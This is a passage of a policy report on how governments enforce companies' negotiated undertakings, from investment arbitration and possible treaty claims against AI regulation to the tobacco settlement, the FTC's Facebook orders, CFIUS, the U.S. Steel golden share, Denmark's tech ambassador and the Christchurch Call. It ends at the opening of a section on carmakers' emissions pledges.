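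Ecuador did better with counterclaims under its own environmental law. It had taken over two Amazon oil blocks from Burlington and its partner Perenco after a dispute about a steep new levy on oil revenue. Both companies won their treaty claims. Ecuador counterclaimed for polluted soil and neglected equipment, and Burlington agreed not to contest the tribunal's power to decide the counterclaims. Ecuadorian law made operators strictly liable for pollution, so Ecuador did not have to prove negligence. The tribunals could measure the damage through soil samples and site visits.

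Ecuador recovered money through both counterclaims, but only about 11 per cent of what the company won in one case and 12 per cent in the other. The companies' awards shown above are before subtracting the counterclaims, and an annulment committee later reduced Perenco's somewhat. Ecuador had asked for more than $2 billion. It could not have brought either claim at ICSID if the companies had not sued, and the Amazonian communities near the wells were not parties to the cases. Court supervision of a company's settlement with a government is a more direct way to enforce the company's duties.

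### Does arbitration deter regulation?

Campaigners accuse investors of threatening arbitration, known as investor-state dispute settlement (ISDS), to block laws they dislike. *ISDS vs. the Climate* (Perrone, Sullivan and Changoe, 2026) calls it "regulatory chill" when a state weakens, withdraws or does not enforce a legitimate measure because of such a threat. *Ending Investor-State Dispute Settlement Mechanisms* (2026), from CCSI, a research centre at Columbia University, describes the effect as pervasive. It also cites a 2019 award of $6 billion against Pakistan, of which $4 billion was for the lost profits of a mining project that had never begun operating.

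The best-known example is the tobacco company Philip Morris's claim against Australia. In April 2010 the Australian government announced that cigarettes would have to be sold in plain packs. In February 2011, Philip Morris transferred its Australian business to a subsidiary in Hong Kong, which had an investment treaty with Australia. The subsidiary began arbitration in November 2011, as the law was passing through Parliament, and argued that Australia was expropriating its trademarks.

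The tribunal dismissed the case in December 2015 without deciding whether plain packaging breached the treaty. It held that Philip Morris had abused its rights by restructuring to gain treaty protection when the dispute was already foreseeable. Australia kept its law throughout, but it spent about A$24 million on its defence and recovered only about half.

The effect on New Zealand was clearer. In 2013 its government said it would introduce plain packaging but wait for the outcome of the legal challenges to Australia's law before bringing it into force. New Zealand's parliament passed the legislation in 2016. Several countries had also challenged Australia at the World Trade Organization, so investment arbitration was not the only reason for the delay.

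Researchers have found mixed evidence of regulatory chill beyond such cases. In a 2014 doctoral thesis, Christine Côté found no clear sign of an effect on health, safety and environmental regulation. In a 2020 study of tobacco rules across many countries, Carolina Moehlecke found that governments tended to delay a measure when an investor was already challenging a similar one elsewhere. The two results are compatible, because officials who write routine rules may never think about investment treaties, while a large, well-publicised case can make other governments wait for the result.

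Cases in which the threat of arbitration changed a state's decision are hard to identify. Uber gave Colombia notice of a treaty dispute in December 2019, after an order against its service there. A Colombian court revoked the order a few months later, and Lightfoot and colleagues note that Uber had not registered a claim. The timing does not show that the threat influenced the judges. The argument that such threats deter states has lately spread from legislation to individual decisions. *Investment Arbitration as Ransom?* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) uses the phrase "administrative chill" in discussing a claim against Luxembourg by Mikhail Fridman, a businessman under EU sanctions.

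Defenders of the system reply that tribunals normally award compensation rather than strike down laws. Tribunals also accept that a state may regulate in the public interest if it acts in good faith, follows a fair procedure and does not discriminate. Philip Morris lost a similar case against Uruguay on the merits in 2016 and had to contribute $7 million to that country's costs.

The reply is strongest for wealthy states. If an investor threatening a $1 billion claim has a 30 per cent chance of winning damages, and would then receive 40 per cent of its claim on average, the expected cost to the state is $120 million plus legal fees. Australia could accept that risk to reduce smoking. A government with an annual budget of $3 billion may be more worried about the small chance of having to pay the full $1 billion.

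Investment treaties are meant to deter some state actions, such as confiscation, but a state that passes a health law can face the same threat of damages until a tribunal decides whether the law is legitimate, which can take years. Dismissing weak claims sooner and letting states recover their full legal costs when they win would help more than another declaration of the state's right to regulate.

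### Leaving and reforming the system

A state can leave the ICSID Convention on six months' notice, but it remains bound by any consent it gave before the notice. Ecuador, which left in January 2010 and rejoined in 2021, still had to defend the cases that Burlington and Perenco had filed in 2008. Leaving also does not end the state's investment treaties, which may let investors bring claims in a different forum.

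Investment treaties often contain sunset clauses, which protect existing investments for years after a state withdraws. The United Kingdom left the Energy Charter Treaty in April 2025 and the European Union in June 2025, but the treaty protects earlier investments for another twenty years. Treaty partners can agree to cancel a sunset clause, though investors may dispute whether the cancellation applies to them. *Does the EU's Exit From the Energy Charter Treaty Foreshadow the Demise* (Gantz, 2024) traces Western governments' discomfort with investor claims back to 1998, when opposition from the United States, Canada and France ended talks on a multilateral investment agreement. In November 2026, the Asser Institute's *Ending ISDS to deliver the transition away from fossil fuels* announced an event at that year's UN climate conference on how states could end investor-state arbitration.

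Other states are rewriting their treaties. India's 2015 model treaty requires investors to pursue local remedies for five years before starting arbitration. WilmerHale's *The India-Israel BIT* (2026) describes India's new treaty with Israel as its first with a member of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, since India overhauled its treaties between 2015 and 2017.

Governments are also negotiating at the United Nations over a permanent appeals tribunal, which could resolve conflicts like the one between the two SGS decisions. ICSID has commented on whether states could modify the Convention to allow it. A formal amendment would need every member state's approval, so supporters will probably have to set up the tribunal through a separate agreement among willing governments.

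A state that withdraws may lose less foreign investment than the treaties' drafters expected. In 2021 the economists Josef Brada, Zdenek Drabek and Ichiro Iwasaki combined the results of many earlier studies and found that investment treaties had almost no effect on foreign investment. Brazil has attracted large amounts of foreign investment without joining ICSID or accepting investor-state arbitration in its treaties. A treaty may still matter to a particular investor in a country with unreliable courts, even if it has little effect on total investment.

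### Claims against AI regulation

An American AI developer cannot use an investment treaty against its own government, but it might use one against another country that restricts its models. According to Daily Jus' *Artificial intelligence disputes in investment treaty arbitrations* (2026), such disputes are very likely as states tighten their rules on systems that foreign companies have spent heavily to build.

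Technology companies have brought few treaty claims so far, and most of those that Lightfoot and colleagues list do not concern new regulation. A developer would first have to show that it had an investment in the host state's territory. A data centre would probably qualify, but a company that serves users from servers abroad might count only as an exporter of services. No tribunal has settled whether data is a protected investment. On the merits, a state could probably defend a proportionate rule against an untested risk if it applied the rule equally to local firms. It would be more vulnerable to a claim if it welcomed a foreign developer and then banned its product without warning, especially if a domestic rival benefited.

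Governments will often cite national security, but this defence has only partly protected them in earlier cases. India cancelled a satellite contract with the company Devas on security grounds, and two groups of foreign investors sued. One tribunal rejected India's security defence. The other reduced the damages after accepting that security had accounted for 60 per cent of the decision, according to White & Case's *National security implications in ISDS vis-à-vis AI regulation*.

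Several disputes over technology and security are under way. The Chinese company Huawei is suing Sweden over its exclusion from 5G telephone networks. The Chinese owner of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker, has threatened the Netherlands with an $8 billion claim after the government intervened in the business. A government that wants to stay free to restrict AI can negotiate a treaty exception that lets it judge its own security needs, but older treaties often lack this exception.

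Even a developer with a good case may decide not to bring it. Lightfoot and colleagues observe that suing the government of an important market will often be unattractive, and that technology companies generally prefer to settle.

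## When have governments made companies keep negotiated undertakings?

Investment tribunals seldom hear states' claims against companies, so a government that wants something from a company usually relies on its domestic powers. It can sue or refuse to approve a merger, then offer to relent in return for promises. California's attorney general had such leverage over OpenAI in 2025. In the United States, these promises have held up best where officials could easily count what the company owed, as with cash payments. Promises about how a company handles data have been much harder to police.

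### The tobacco settlement

By 1998 dozens of states were suing the largest American cigarette makers for the cost of treating sick smokers. A national deal reached in 1997 needed an act of Congress, but the bill died in the Senate in June 1998. That November the states' attorneys general signed a settlement that did not need Congress. According to *The Master Settlement Agreement*, a page from the National Association of Attorneys General, 52 states and territories (46 of them states) settled with the four largest tobacco companies. The other four states had already settled for a total of about $40 billion, which gave the companies some idea of what fighting the rest might cost.

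The tobacco companies agreed to pay the states every year, with no end date. The American Museum of Tort Law's *'98 Tobacco Settlement* estimates the total at $206 billion for the first 25 years. The companies also gave up billboards, cartoon characters and branded clothing. According to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, they had to contribute $300 million a year for five years to a public education programme aimed at youth smoking. In return, the states dropped their claims for health costs, though individual smokers could still sue.

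The companies admitted nothing, and no court had yet ruled on the states' allegations. In a suit over more than $84 million in payments, the New Mexico Attorney General (2022) later pointed out that the federal government had proved similar allegations against several of the same companies in 2006.

Courts in each state adopted the main restrictions as a consent decree, so an attorney general who suspected a breach could ask the same court for an order or a fine. In 2002 a California judge fined R.J. Reynolds $20 million for advertising in magazines that many teenagers read, although an appeal court later told the judge to reconsider the amount. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids says the ban on targeting young people stopped some magazine advertising, but thinks the states could have enforced it more vigorously.

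Collecting the money was simpler. An independent auditor calculates the total due each year. Each company's share depends on how many cigarettes it ships, which the auditor can check against federal tax records. The payments therefore work much like a tax on cigarettes. Within days of signing, the companies raised prices by 45 cents a pack, and smokers have since paid most of the cost.

### Charging the companies that stayed out

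A small manufacturer that had not signed owed the states nothing, so it could undercut the companies that had. The states would lose money too, because their income fell when the signatories sold less.

The states solved most of this problem with escrow laws, which require a manufacturer outside the settlement to deposit a fixed sum in a bank account for every cigarette it sells in the state. The deposit reached about 1.9 cents a cigarette in 2007, or 38 cents a pack before adjustment for inflation, which roughly matched what signatories paid. The manufacturer still owns the money and earns the interest, but it cannot withdraw the deposit for 25 years, in case the state wins a judgment against it. Legislators justified this as a safeguard against companies that might sell cigarettes for a few years, pay out the profits and leave nothing for the state to collect. The deposits also removed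 most of the price advantage of staying out. By October 2018 the settlement bound more than 50 manufacturers, according to the Public Health Law Center's *The Master Settlement Agreement* (2019). Some small manufacturers sued, arguing that the states were enforcing a cartel for the big companies, but federal courts generally upheld the laws.

Under the first version of the escrow laws, a manufacturer could take back whatever it had deposited beyond the state's own share of the national payments it would have owed as a signatory. A company that sold all its cigarettes in a state entitled to 2 per cent of those payments could deposit $1 million and immediately recover about $980,000. Small manufacturers concentrated their sales in a few states until most legislatures closed the loophole. Tobacco Law Blog's *Arbitration Panel Rules Against State of New Mexico* (2013) reports that the auditor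 calculated that signatories had lost about 8 per cent of the market to non-signatories between 1997 and 2003.

That loss started a dispute that has lasted more than twenty years. If the signatories lose more than two percentage points of market share, and the settlement was a significant cause, they may cut that year's payment by 3 per cent for each point beyond the first two, so an eight-point loss means a cut of about 18 per cent. A state that "diligently enforced" its escrow law avoids the cut, and the states that did not must absorb its portion as well as their own. Smokeshop (2012), a trade magazine, noted that the settlement does not define diligent enforcement.

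Three former federal judges decide these disputes in binding arbitration (award published by the Maryland Attorney General). The first panel ruled in 2013 on payments for cigarettes sold in 2003. It considered eight factors, including how much escrow money a state had collected and how many lawsuits it had filed. New York won, but New Mexico lost (Haynes and Andrews 2013, *Disputed 2003 MSA Payments Resolved*). Wisconsin later won about $14 million that the companies had withheld over its enforcement in 2004 (Wisconsin Department of Justice).

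Other states settled rather than keep waiting. When Iowa settled, it had received none of the disputed money from more than 18 years earlier, according to Tobacco Law Blog. Washington state accepted $277 million from R.J. Reynolds and others in April 2025 and then about $66 million from Philip Morris, according to Tobacco Reporter's *PM to Pay Washington $66M Under MSA Deal*. Those deals cover years up to 2015, and Washington is still arbitrating over later years.

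The tobacco companies have nevertheless paid most of what they owed for more than a quarter of a century, a far better record than the East India Company's with its £500,000 a year. The states enforced the payments mainly by making it unprofitable for rivals to stay out of the settlement, and less by threatening punishment. But the states also came to depend on cigarette sales, because they receive less when people stop smoking. Iowa passed a law to sell bonds backed by the settlement, and New Mexico's attorney general said the payments funded essential services.

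### Facebook's 2012 order

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, accused Facebook in 2011 of making public some information that users had marked as private. Facebook avoided a trial by accepting an order that became final in August 2012. The company promised not to misrepresent its privacy practices, to get users' consent before overriding their settings, and to run a privacy programme that an outside firm would assess every two years. The Commission, not a court, issued the order, so it was not strictly a consent decree. The government could still ask a court to fine Facebook for each violation, and by 2019 the maximum fine was $42,530.

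According to the FTC (2019), Facebook began breaking the order within four months. Its main privacy page had told users that apps installed by their friends could collect their data. Facebook removed the notice but went on sharing the data. In April 2014 it announced that it would stop, but privately told developers with existing apps that they could continue for another year. The FTC alleged that some developers were still collecting the data in 2018.

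PricewaterhouseCoopers, the outside assessor, was reviewing Facebook's privacy programme when Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, obtained data on millions of users through a personality quiz. The FTC opened its investigation only in March 2018, after journalists reported what Cambridge Analytica had done.

In July 2019 the Commission voted three to two to settle for $5 billion, almost twenty times the previous record for a privacy case. Facebook also accepted a new twenty-year order with much stronger monitoring. The assessor must do its own sampling and testing rather than rely mainly on what managers say, and the FTC can remove the assessor. Facebook must report, within 30 days of discovery, any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, must certify every quarter that the company is running the privacy programme the order requires,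 and he faces civil and criminal penalties if a certificate is false.

### Did $5 billion deter?

The FTC presented the $5 billion penalty as a warning to every company that handles personal data, but the two dissenting commissioners disagreed. Chopra (2019), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, argued that Facebook had probably gained more than that by breaking the order, because misleading users had helped it attract app developers and advertisers. Facebook's revenue in 2018 was $55.8 billion, so the penalty equaled about 33 days of revenue.

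Chopra compared the case with a 2012 settlement in which Google paid $22.5 million for breaking an FTC order. The Commission estimated that Google had gained about $4 million, so the penalty was more than five times that. By that standard, $5 billion was enough only if Facebook had gained less than about $900 million. Chopra complained that the majority had cited no estimate of Facebook's gain, though he did not give one either.

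Facebook's share price rose when news of the penalty leaked, according to MIT Technology Review's *Forget the fine, we should have taken Facebook to court*. The rise is weaker evidence that the penalty was lenient than it seems, because Facebook had told investors in April to expect a fine of $3 billion to $5 billion, and they may have been relieved that it was no worse.

The chance of getting caught matters as much as the size of the fine. If Facebook had expected in 2012 a 50% chance of escaping detection, a $5 billion fine would have outweighed gains of only up to $2.5 billion. Its actual chance of escaping may have been higher, since the assessor missed the violations and journalists prompted the investigation.

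The settlement also released Facebook from all claims that it had already broken the 2012 order, including claims over breaches the FTC had not discovered. It gave executives similar protection, although Chopra said the majority could not cite any deposition of Zuckerberg or another officer. Chopra conceded that the outcome of a trial would have been uncertain. But the majority could have taken the money while preserving claims against individuals, as the Justice Department's guidelines recommend. Executives may worry more about their own liability than about a fine the company will pay.

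Judge Timothy Kelly approved the FTC's settlement with Facebook in April 2020. EPIC's *Court Approves FTC-Facebook Deal, But Says Data Protection Laws Need Updating* (2020) reports that he called the alleged conduct "stunning" and said he might have chosen different remedies. But he thought a judge reviewing a government settlement had to defer to the government's choice of remedies. He warned that he might defer less if Facebook came back to court.

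In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta (formerly Facebook) of breaking the new order too, and proposed to ban it from profiting from data about users under 18. In late 2024 the commissioners were still working out how much power they had to rewrite the order, judging by the documents listed in the FTC's *Facebook, Inc., In the Matter of* (2025).

### Security agreements with foreign buyers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government departments led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses. If it sees a threat to national security, it can refer the deal to the president, who may block it. More often the buyer signs a national security agreement and the purchase goes ahead. The agreement might restrict access to sensitive data or require the company to appoint American directors.

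T-Mobile, which Germany's Deutsche Telekom controls, signed such an agreement in 2018 so that it could merge with Sprint. CFIUS found that between August 2020 and June 2021 T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and had not reported some of the incidents promptly. In August 2024 CFIUS disclosed a $60 million penalty against the company, the largest the committee had ever imposed. The penalty was about a quarter of 1 per cent of Sprint's $23 billion price. T-Mobile blamed technical problems during the merger, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

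Such penalties were once extremely rare. The law firm Willkie (2024) cites the Treasury as saying that the committee had issued three times as many since the start of 2023 as in the nearly fifty years before. Most were small. One company paid $990,000 for twice failing to keep a notice about its foreign ownership on its website. The committee may respond to minor breaches with just a letter recording the violation. One company received such a letter after transferring assets to a foreign-controlled business in violation of an order.

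The committee has a stronger threat than fines, which a company can budget for. In some circumstances it can reopen its review of a completed purchase, and the president could then order the buyer to sell, which would defeat the purpose of the deal. In another 2024 case, a foreign company had bought part of an American business, but sensitive assets did not go to the protected subsidiary that was supposed to hold them. The parties agreed to pay $18 million, and the buyer agreed to sell its interest in the subsidiary.

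### The golden share in U.S. Steel

A golden share gives its holder a veto over certain company decisions, even if the holder owns no other shares. Governments have often kept one when privatizing a strategic company. Friedman, McAllister and colleagues give the examples of Britain's share in BAE Systems and France's in Thales, both defence companies (*Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement*, 2025).

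President Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying U.S. Steel for $14.9 billion. Donald Trump had also opposed the purchase, but he approved it in June 2025 after Nippon promised to invest $11 billion by 2028 and agreed to give the US government a golden share in U.S. Steel. Nippon argued that the share should expire, perhaps after three or four years, but according to The Spokesman-Review, officials insisted on keeping it permanently.

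The share allows the government to veto:

- reductions in the promised investment
- a new name, a headquarters outside Pittsburgh or incorporation abroad
- transfers of production or jobs out of the United States
- major purchases of competing American businesses
- certain decisions about closing or idling plants, trade, labour and foreign sourcing

The government can also appoint one independent director, but it receives no dividends and cannot sell the share. Trump controls the veto while he is president. Under any other president, the Treasury and Commerce departments will control it, according to the Associated Press's *Trump gets ‘golden share’ power in US Steel buyout*. The companies have described the main terms, but nobody has published the full agreement.

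The agreement was first tested in September 2025, when U.S. Steel said it would stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but would not lay off the roughly 800 workers there. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned that Trump would use the veto, and the company reversed its decision that month, according to the Associated Press' *The White House Says It Blocked US Steel's Decision to Stop Processing* (2025). U.S. Steel said only that it had found a solution. In March 2026 it restarted a blast furnace at the plant, citing customer demand (U.S. Steel, 2026). The threat probably explains the September reversal, but the agreement protects Granite City only until 2027, and the company's other plants until 2035.

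A government can use a veto to stop a company from closing a plant, but not to make it build one. Axios' *U.S. Steel, one year after the sale to Japan's Nippon Steel* (2026) reports that Nippon had invested less than $200 million of the promised $11 billion by the end of March 2026. Nippon had approved projects worth $3.2 billion and gave no breakdown of the other $7.8 billion. Large projects start slowly, so this was not yet a breach, but the purchase had nearly tripled Nippon's financial leverage. If Nippon delays without formally reducing its commitment, the government may have to seek penalties or a court order instead of using the veto.

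*White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, a comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, welcomes the golden share because it is flexible. A company can try to persuade the government to allow a particular closure, which an ordinary security agreement might forbid outright. The comment predicts that most legal challenges will fail, since courts cannot review the president's finding that a purchase threatens national security. But a veto with few legal limits lets a president protect a plant for electoral reasons, and outsiders cannot check the decision against the agreement because it is unpublished.

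### Legislatures, monitors and the price of a breach

Critics object that officials can use settlements to make policy without a vote. The attorneys general, for example, signed the tobacco settlement months after Congress had failed to pass a similar deal. State legislatures did vote on the escrow laws, but under heavy financial pressure. According to minutes from the North Dakota Legislature, the state's attorney general, Heidi Heitkamp, told a committee that the state would always receive 35 per cent of its payments if it passed the law, but "could go down to zero" without it. To be sure of full protection, a legislature had to copy the model law almost word for word.

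The objection has less force against CFIUS, since Congress expressly authorized it to negotiate and enforce security agreements. In Facebook's case, according to PYMNTS, Judge Kelly said that concerns about the adequacy of the law were "largely for Congress". A settlement can fill a gap in the law for one company, but that company's competitors remain free to do what it has promised not to do. The states that settled with tobacco companies needed legislation to reach the companies that had not signed.

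Monitoring is harder. Chopra doubted that Facebook had given the FTC all the documents it requested, and said the company had resisted handing over Zuckerberg's files. Companies can also disable a monitor. In a case that CFIUS resolved in 2024, a company's majority shareholders removed all its independent directors, which left nobody on the committee meant to oversee its security agreement. The company paid $8.5 million. U.S. Steel's agreement also relies on a committee of independent directors, though they report to the government as well as to the board. The tobacco auditor has an easier job because tax records provide a separate count of cigarettes.

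A company can treat a fine as a cost of business when it can predict the fine and still expect to profit. Governments can prevent this by tying the penalty to the company's gain, as the FTC did with Google, or by threatening to take away something the company cannot replace with money, such as its ownership of a business. Both approaches require someone to discover the breach.

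## What have tech ambassadors obtained from technology companies?

The American officials who extracted promises from tobacco companies and Facebook could sue or fine them. A small country has much less power over a company based abroad. Denmark tried diplomacy, and in 2017 became the first country to appoint an ambassador to the technology industry. The ambassador's office has persuaded companies to make a few small changes and given the Danish government information and contacts, but it has not announced a binding commitment from any company.

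### An ambassador to an industry

Denmark's foreign minister, Anders Samuelsen, announced the plan for a digital ambassador in January 2017, saying that companies like Google, Apple and Microsoft "affect Denmark just as much as entire countries" (The Local, *Denmark names first ever digital ambassador for Silicon Valley role*, 2017). In May he gave the job to Casper Klynge, then Denmark's ambassador to Indonesia. In *Diplomacy in the Digital Age* (2020), Klynge, Ekman and Waedegaard described a "diplomatic deficit" in which traditional foreign services could not keep up with the speed of technology and the growing influence of multinational companies.

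The ambassador represents Denmark to technology companies worldwide and in international talks on new technologies. Klynge had offices in Copenhagen, Silicon Valley and Beijing, but *Denmark's Tech Diplomacy*, from the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador, now lists only Copenhagen and Silicon Valley. His successor, Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard, took over in 2020 and divides her time between the two, while a deputy works in California.

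When a Danish authority has a problem with a platform, the Danish tech ambassador's office finds someone at the company who can deal with it. The office also reports to Copenhagen on what the companies are planning. This reporting seems to take up more of the staff's time. In 2026 the office advertised for a *Tech Advisor for the Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador in Silicon Valley*, who would mainly monitor companies, write diplomatic cables, build relationships and help with ministers' visits. The job covers online safety, AI and data centres.

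### How many countries followed?

*Tech diplomacy practice in the San Francisco Bay Area* (Ittelson and Rauchbauer, 2023) puts the number of government institutions there at 63, a figure taken from the consultancy Mind the Bridge. One country can have several institutions, and Mind the Bridge's *Government Innovation Outposts in Silicon Valley* (2022) had counted institutions from almost 40 countries a year earlier. Euronews reported the figure in 2024 as 63 countries, citing a study by DiploFoundation, a non-profit that trains diplomats. Many of the institutions are trade offices that help start-ups and look for investors. *Technological diplomacy and the international positioning of small states* (2026) puts the number of countries with tech diplomats at about 20.

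Few countries have copied the Danish model in full. In 2018, France appointed an ambassador for digital affairs with a global mandate. Britain and Canada gave the title of tech envoy to their consuls general in San Francisco. Sweden's cyber ambassador works within the foreign ministry's security department and has no office abroad.

The European Union opened a San Francisco office in September 2022, inside the Irish consulate. Its first head, Gerard de Graaf, had a stronger position than a national envoy because part of his job was to explain two new EU laws to the companies that had to obey them. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover under the Digital Services Act and up to 10 per cent under the Digital Markets Act.

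### What Denmark reported for 2021 to 2023

The Danish office set itself 21 targets for these years and published a short account of each. Only one target required companies to change their conduct, in at least five cases that Danish authorities had raised. The Office of Denmark's Tech Ambassador's *KPI 3* names three:

- Google recognised Greenlandic and Faroese as standard languages in its app store.
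- TikTok was recommending videos of a Danish football star's collapse during a match, and the office put Danish representatives in touch with the company to limit their spread.
- Apple sped up its approval of Coronapas, the government's app for showing vaccination and test results.

These outcomes are small. The companies gave up little revenue, and Apple might have approved the app anyway. The office may have had other successes that it kept confidential. In *KPI 20*, it says it helped resolve "several" cases in which online content threatened Danish children, but it does not name the companies or say what they did.

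Most of the other results concern access to companies. Three Danish ministers visited platforms to discuss child safety. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Denmark arranged closed meetings about Russian disinformation between Ukrainian officials, civil society groups and technology companies (*KPI 19*). It also helped other governments reach platform executives in emergencies (*KPI 21*). The office reported these activities but not what the companies did afterwards.

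The office also did well at gathering information. It sent home about 20 cables and analyses a year, twice its target, according to *KPI 6*. The office says these were pivotal to Danish digital policy, but it does not identify a decision they changed. It also contributed to drafting the two EU laws. Nobody has measured its influence on them, but if its reports improved the laws, that would probably matter more than any favour from Apple.

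The main joint statement was the Copenhagen Pledge, part of a Danish initiative called Tech for Democracy. More than 200 governments, companies and civil society groups signed this "political commitment" to make technology serve democracy, according to DIIS's *Tech for democracy*. The initiative also produced ten coalitions on problems such as online violence against women. The office had an explicit target of creating one to monitor potential genocide, but acknowledges in *KPI 12* that it failed to do so. *Tech for Democracy*, a review of the initiative, warned that companies "continue to set the pace and direction" of change in society.

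The Danish government also formally asked the leading platforms to be more transparent and to give researchers better access. The office counts the request itself as an achievement in *KPI 1* and does not mention a reply. The Digital Services Act later made some of this access compulsory. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million under the act, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

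Denmark's largest diplomatic success may have been with other governments. Denmark says that all 27 EU members backed its plan for a common digital diplomacy, and that this led directly to the San Francisco office (*KPI 9*).

### The Christchurch Call

A joint pledge by governments and companies may achieve more than requests from a single country. On 15 March 2019 a gunman murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and broadcast the attack live on Facebook for 17 minutes. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the next 24 hours. It blocked 1.2 million of them during upload, but about 300,000 appeared on the site before it removed them.

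Two months later, New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, and France's president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call in Paris. Its first supporters were seventeen countries, the European Commission and eight companies, including Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Amazon. The United States stayed out, citing freedom of expression, but joined in 2021. Denmark also joined, and its tech ambassador's office lists the Call among the forums where it has worked on policy (*KPI 2*).

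The companies promised to prevent people from uploading and spreading terrorist and violent extremist content, reduce the risks of livestreaming, review algorithms that might lead users towards such material, and report regularly on their work. Governments promised to enforce their laws and address the causes of extremism. All these commitments were voluntary, with no numerical targets or penalties.

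The Call did lead to a stronger institution. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube had founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism in 2017 as a loose industry group. After the Call, they turned it into an independent organisation with its own staff, although companies still funded it and controlled its board. They also agreed on a procedure for attacks filmed and posted online. Members share digital fingerprints of the video, called hashes, so that each company can recognise and block copies. Members first used this procedure in October 2019, after a gunman attacked a synagogue in Halle, Germany, and streamed it on Twitch, which Amazon owns. About 2,200 people watched the recording before Twitch removed it.

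In 2021, New Zealand and France asked supporters of the Christchurch Call about their progress. The responses suggested that supporters had improved at handling emergencies but had much more work to do on algorithms and transparency. This evidence is weak because governments and companies were largely describing their own performance.

A racist attack in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022 was a harder test of the Call. The gunman killed ten people and streamed the shooting on Twitch, which cut him off within two minutes of the first shots. Facebook had not stopped the Christchurch broadcast before it ended. But copies of the Buffalo video still spread widely, and the Washington Post found that Facebook had left a link to one online for more than ten hours. New York's attorney general investigated, concluded that even two minutes was too long, and recommended legislation, including restrictions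 on livestreaming. She also criticised 4chan, a message board that had helped to radicalise the gunman and had never joined the Call. Some tobacco companies similarly stayed out of the tobacco settlement, but the states could pass laws to make them pay.

The promise about algorithms produced much less. In September 2022 New Zealand, the United States, Twitter and Microsoft announced a project to let outside researchers study recommendation systems without seeing users' private data. Elon Musk bought Twitter the following month, and the first trials took place at LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns, and the French video site Dailymotion. These trials tested whether such research was technically possible and did not show that any large platform had stopped recommending extremist material.

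The Call probably made companies faster at dealing with videos of attacks. No large platform wants to host them, and each one benefits when the others share hashes. But a company could lose money by changing its algorithms, because they keep users watching. The Call's effect is also hard to separate from that of legislation. Australia made it a crime in April 2019 for platforms to leave such videos up, and since June 2022 an EU regulation has required platforms to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order, with fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover for companies that systematically disobey. New Zealand and France handed the coordination of the Call to a new non-profit foundation in 2024.

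### Influence without sanctions

Supporters of tech diplomacy can reasonably argue that governments need to understand a technology before they regulate it. A diplomat who talks to engineers and executives every week may hear about a product long before it reaches Denmark. Companies benefit too. Ittelson and Rauchbauer drew on interviews with 37 diplomats and company staff, and the companies attributed part of Denmark's success to its having one recognisable person to call. (Rauchbauer had been Austria's tech envoy in San Francisco, so he was not a detached observer.)

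Small states can also combine their influence. Denmark and Australia have held an annual retreat in the San Francisco area for diplomats and companies since 2019. In 2022 they formalised a network of ambassadors from more than 20 countries, according to *KPI 10*, and the office now reports more than 30 countries at the retreat. A company has more reason to listen to thirty governments than to one, particularly if they might all pass the same law. So far, the network's members have mostly exchanged views and have not publicly threatened a company with joint action. Poorer countries, which have the least influence on their own, seldom have a tech diplomat in the area.

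The main weakness of tech ambassadors is that they cannot punish a company for refusing a request. Jovan Kurbalija, DiploFoundation's director, told Euronews that Denmark could not negotiate AI rules with the companies because that was the EU's responsibility. Engtoft Meldgaard presented diplomacy as an addition to EU legislation in *Tech ambassadørens indledende bemærkninger* (2024), her opening remarks to a Danish parliamentary committee. She also spoke of an enormous imbalance between large technology companies and countries, and said the companies were ten steps ahead.

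Critics also object that sending an ambassador treats a company as the equal of a state. The title has no such legal effect, and a company still cannot sign a treaty. Governments use it partly to show executives that the visitor is important. But the title can encourage ministers to negotiate matters they could settle by law. Denmark's foreign ministry now seems aware of this risk. Its 2024 strategy, *A Responsible Technological Future for Denmark and the World*, states that setting the rules for technology "remains a political responsibility".

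A more practical difficulty is that the office wants several things from the same companies. Klynge's original mandate included attracting investment to Denmark, and the targets for 2021 to 2023 included ten export or investment opportunities. An official who hopes a company will invest in Denmark may hesitate to criticise it in public.

Klynge left in 2020 to run Microsoft's government affairs in Europe. There is no evidence that he favoured Microsoft while ambassador, and Denmark gained from having someone the industry respected. But his successors know that the companies they deal with may later offer them much better-paid work. Denmark could require a waiting period before a tech ambassador joins such a company. This potential conflict of interest will probably come up again, because the 2024 strategy also calls for recruiting experts from the industry.

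Denmark has turned to legislation on child safety, one of the subjects its diplomats raised most often. In November 2025 the government proposed to ban children under 15 from social media, though some parents could give permission from age 13. The digital affairs minister, Caroline Stage, said that 94 per cent of Danish children under 13 had a profile on at least one platform, according to PBS News' *Denmark's government aims to ban access to social media for children*. Many platforms had rules against users that young, but these had plainly not worked. By June 2026, Danish political parties had agreed on 14 initiatives, including a national minimum age for some platforms, strict requirements for the companies and strong supervision, according to Better Internet for Kids' *DK Country Profile 2026* (2026).

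## When have industry pledges to governments been kept?

Denmark's tech ambassador could only ask companies to change, but when the European Commission asked carmakers to cut their cars' emissions in the 1990s, it could also threaten to propose a law. The carmakers promised to meet a precise target, and they cut emissions substantially but still missed it. In other cases, companies have mostly kept such promises when outsiders could measure the results and each company stood to lose something by falling short.

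### The carmakers' 140 grams

In 1995 the average new car sold in the European Union emitted 186 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre. EU governments wanted 120 grams by 2005, or by 2010 at the latest. In July 1998 the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association (ACEA) promised to reach 140 grams by 2008, which would close about 70 per cent of the gap. The European Parliament had wanted legal limits instead, according to the European Commission's *Implementing the EC strategy to reduce CO2 emissions from cars* (1998).

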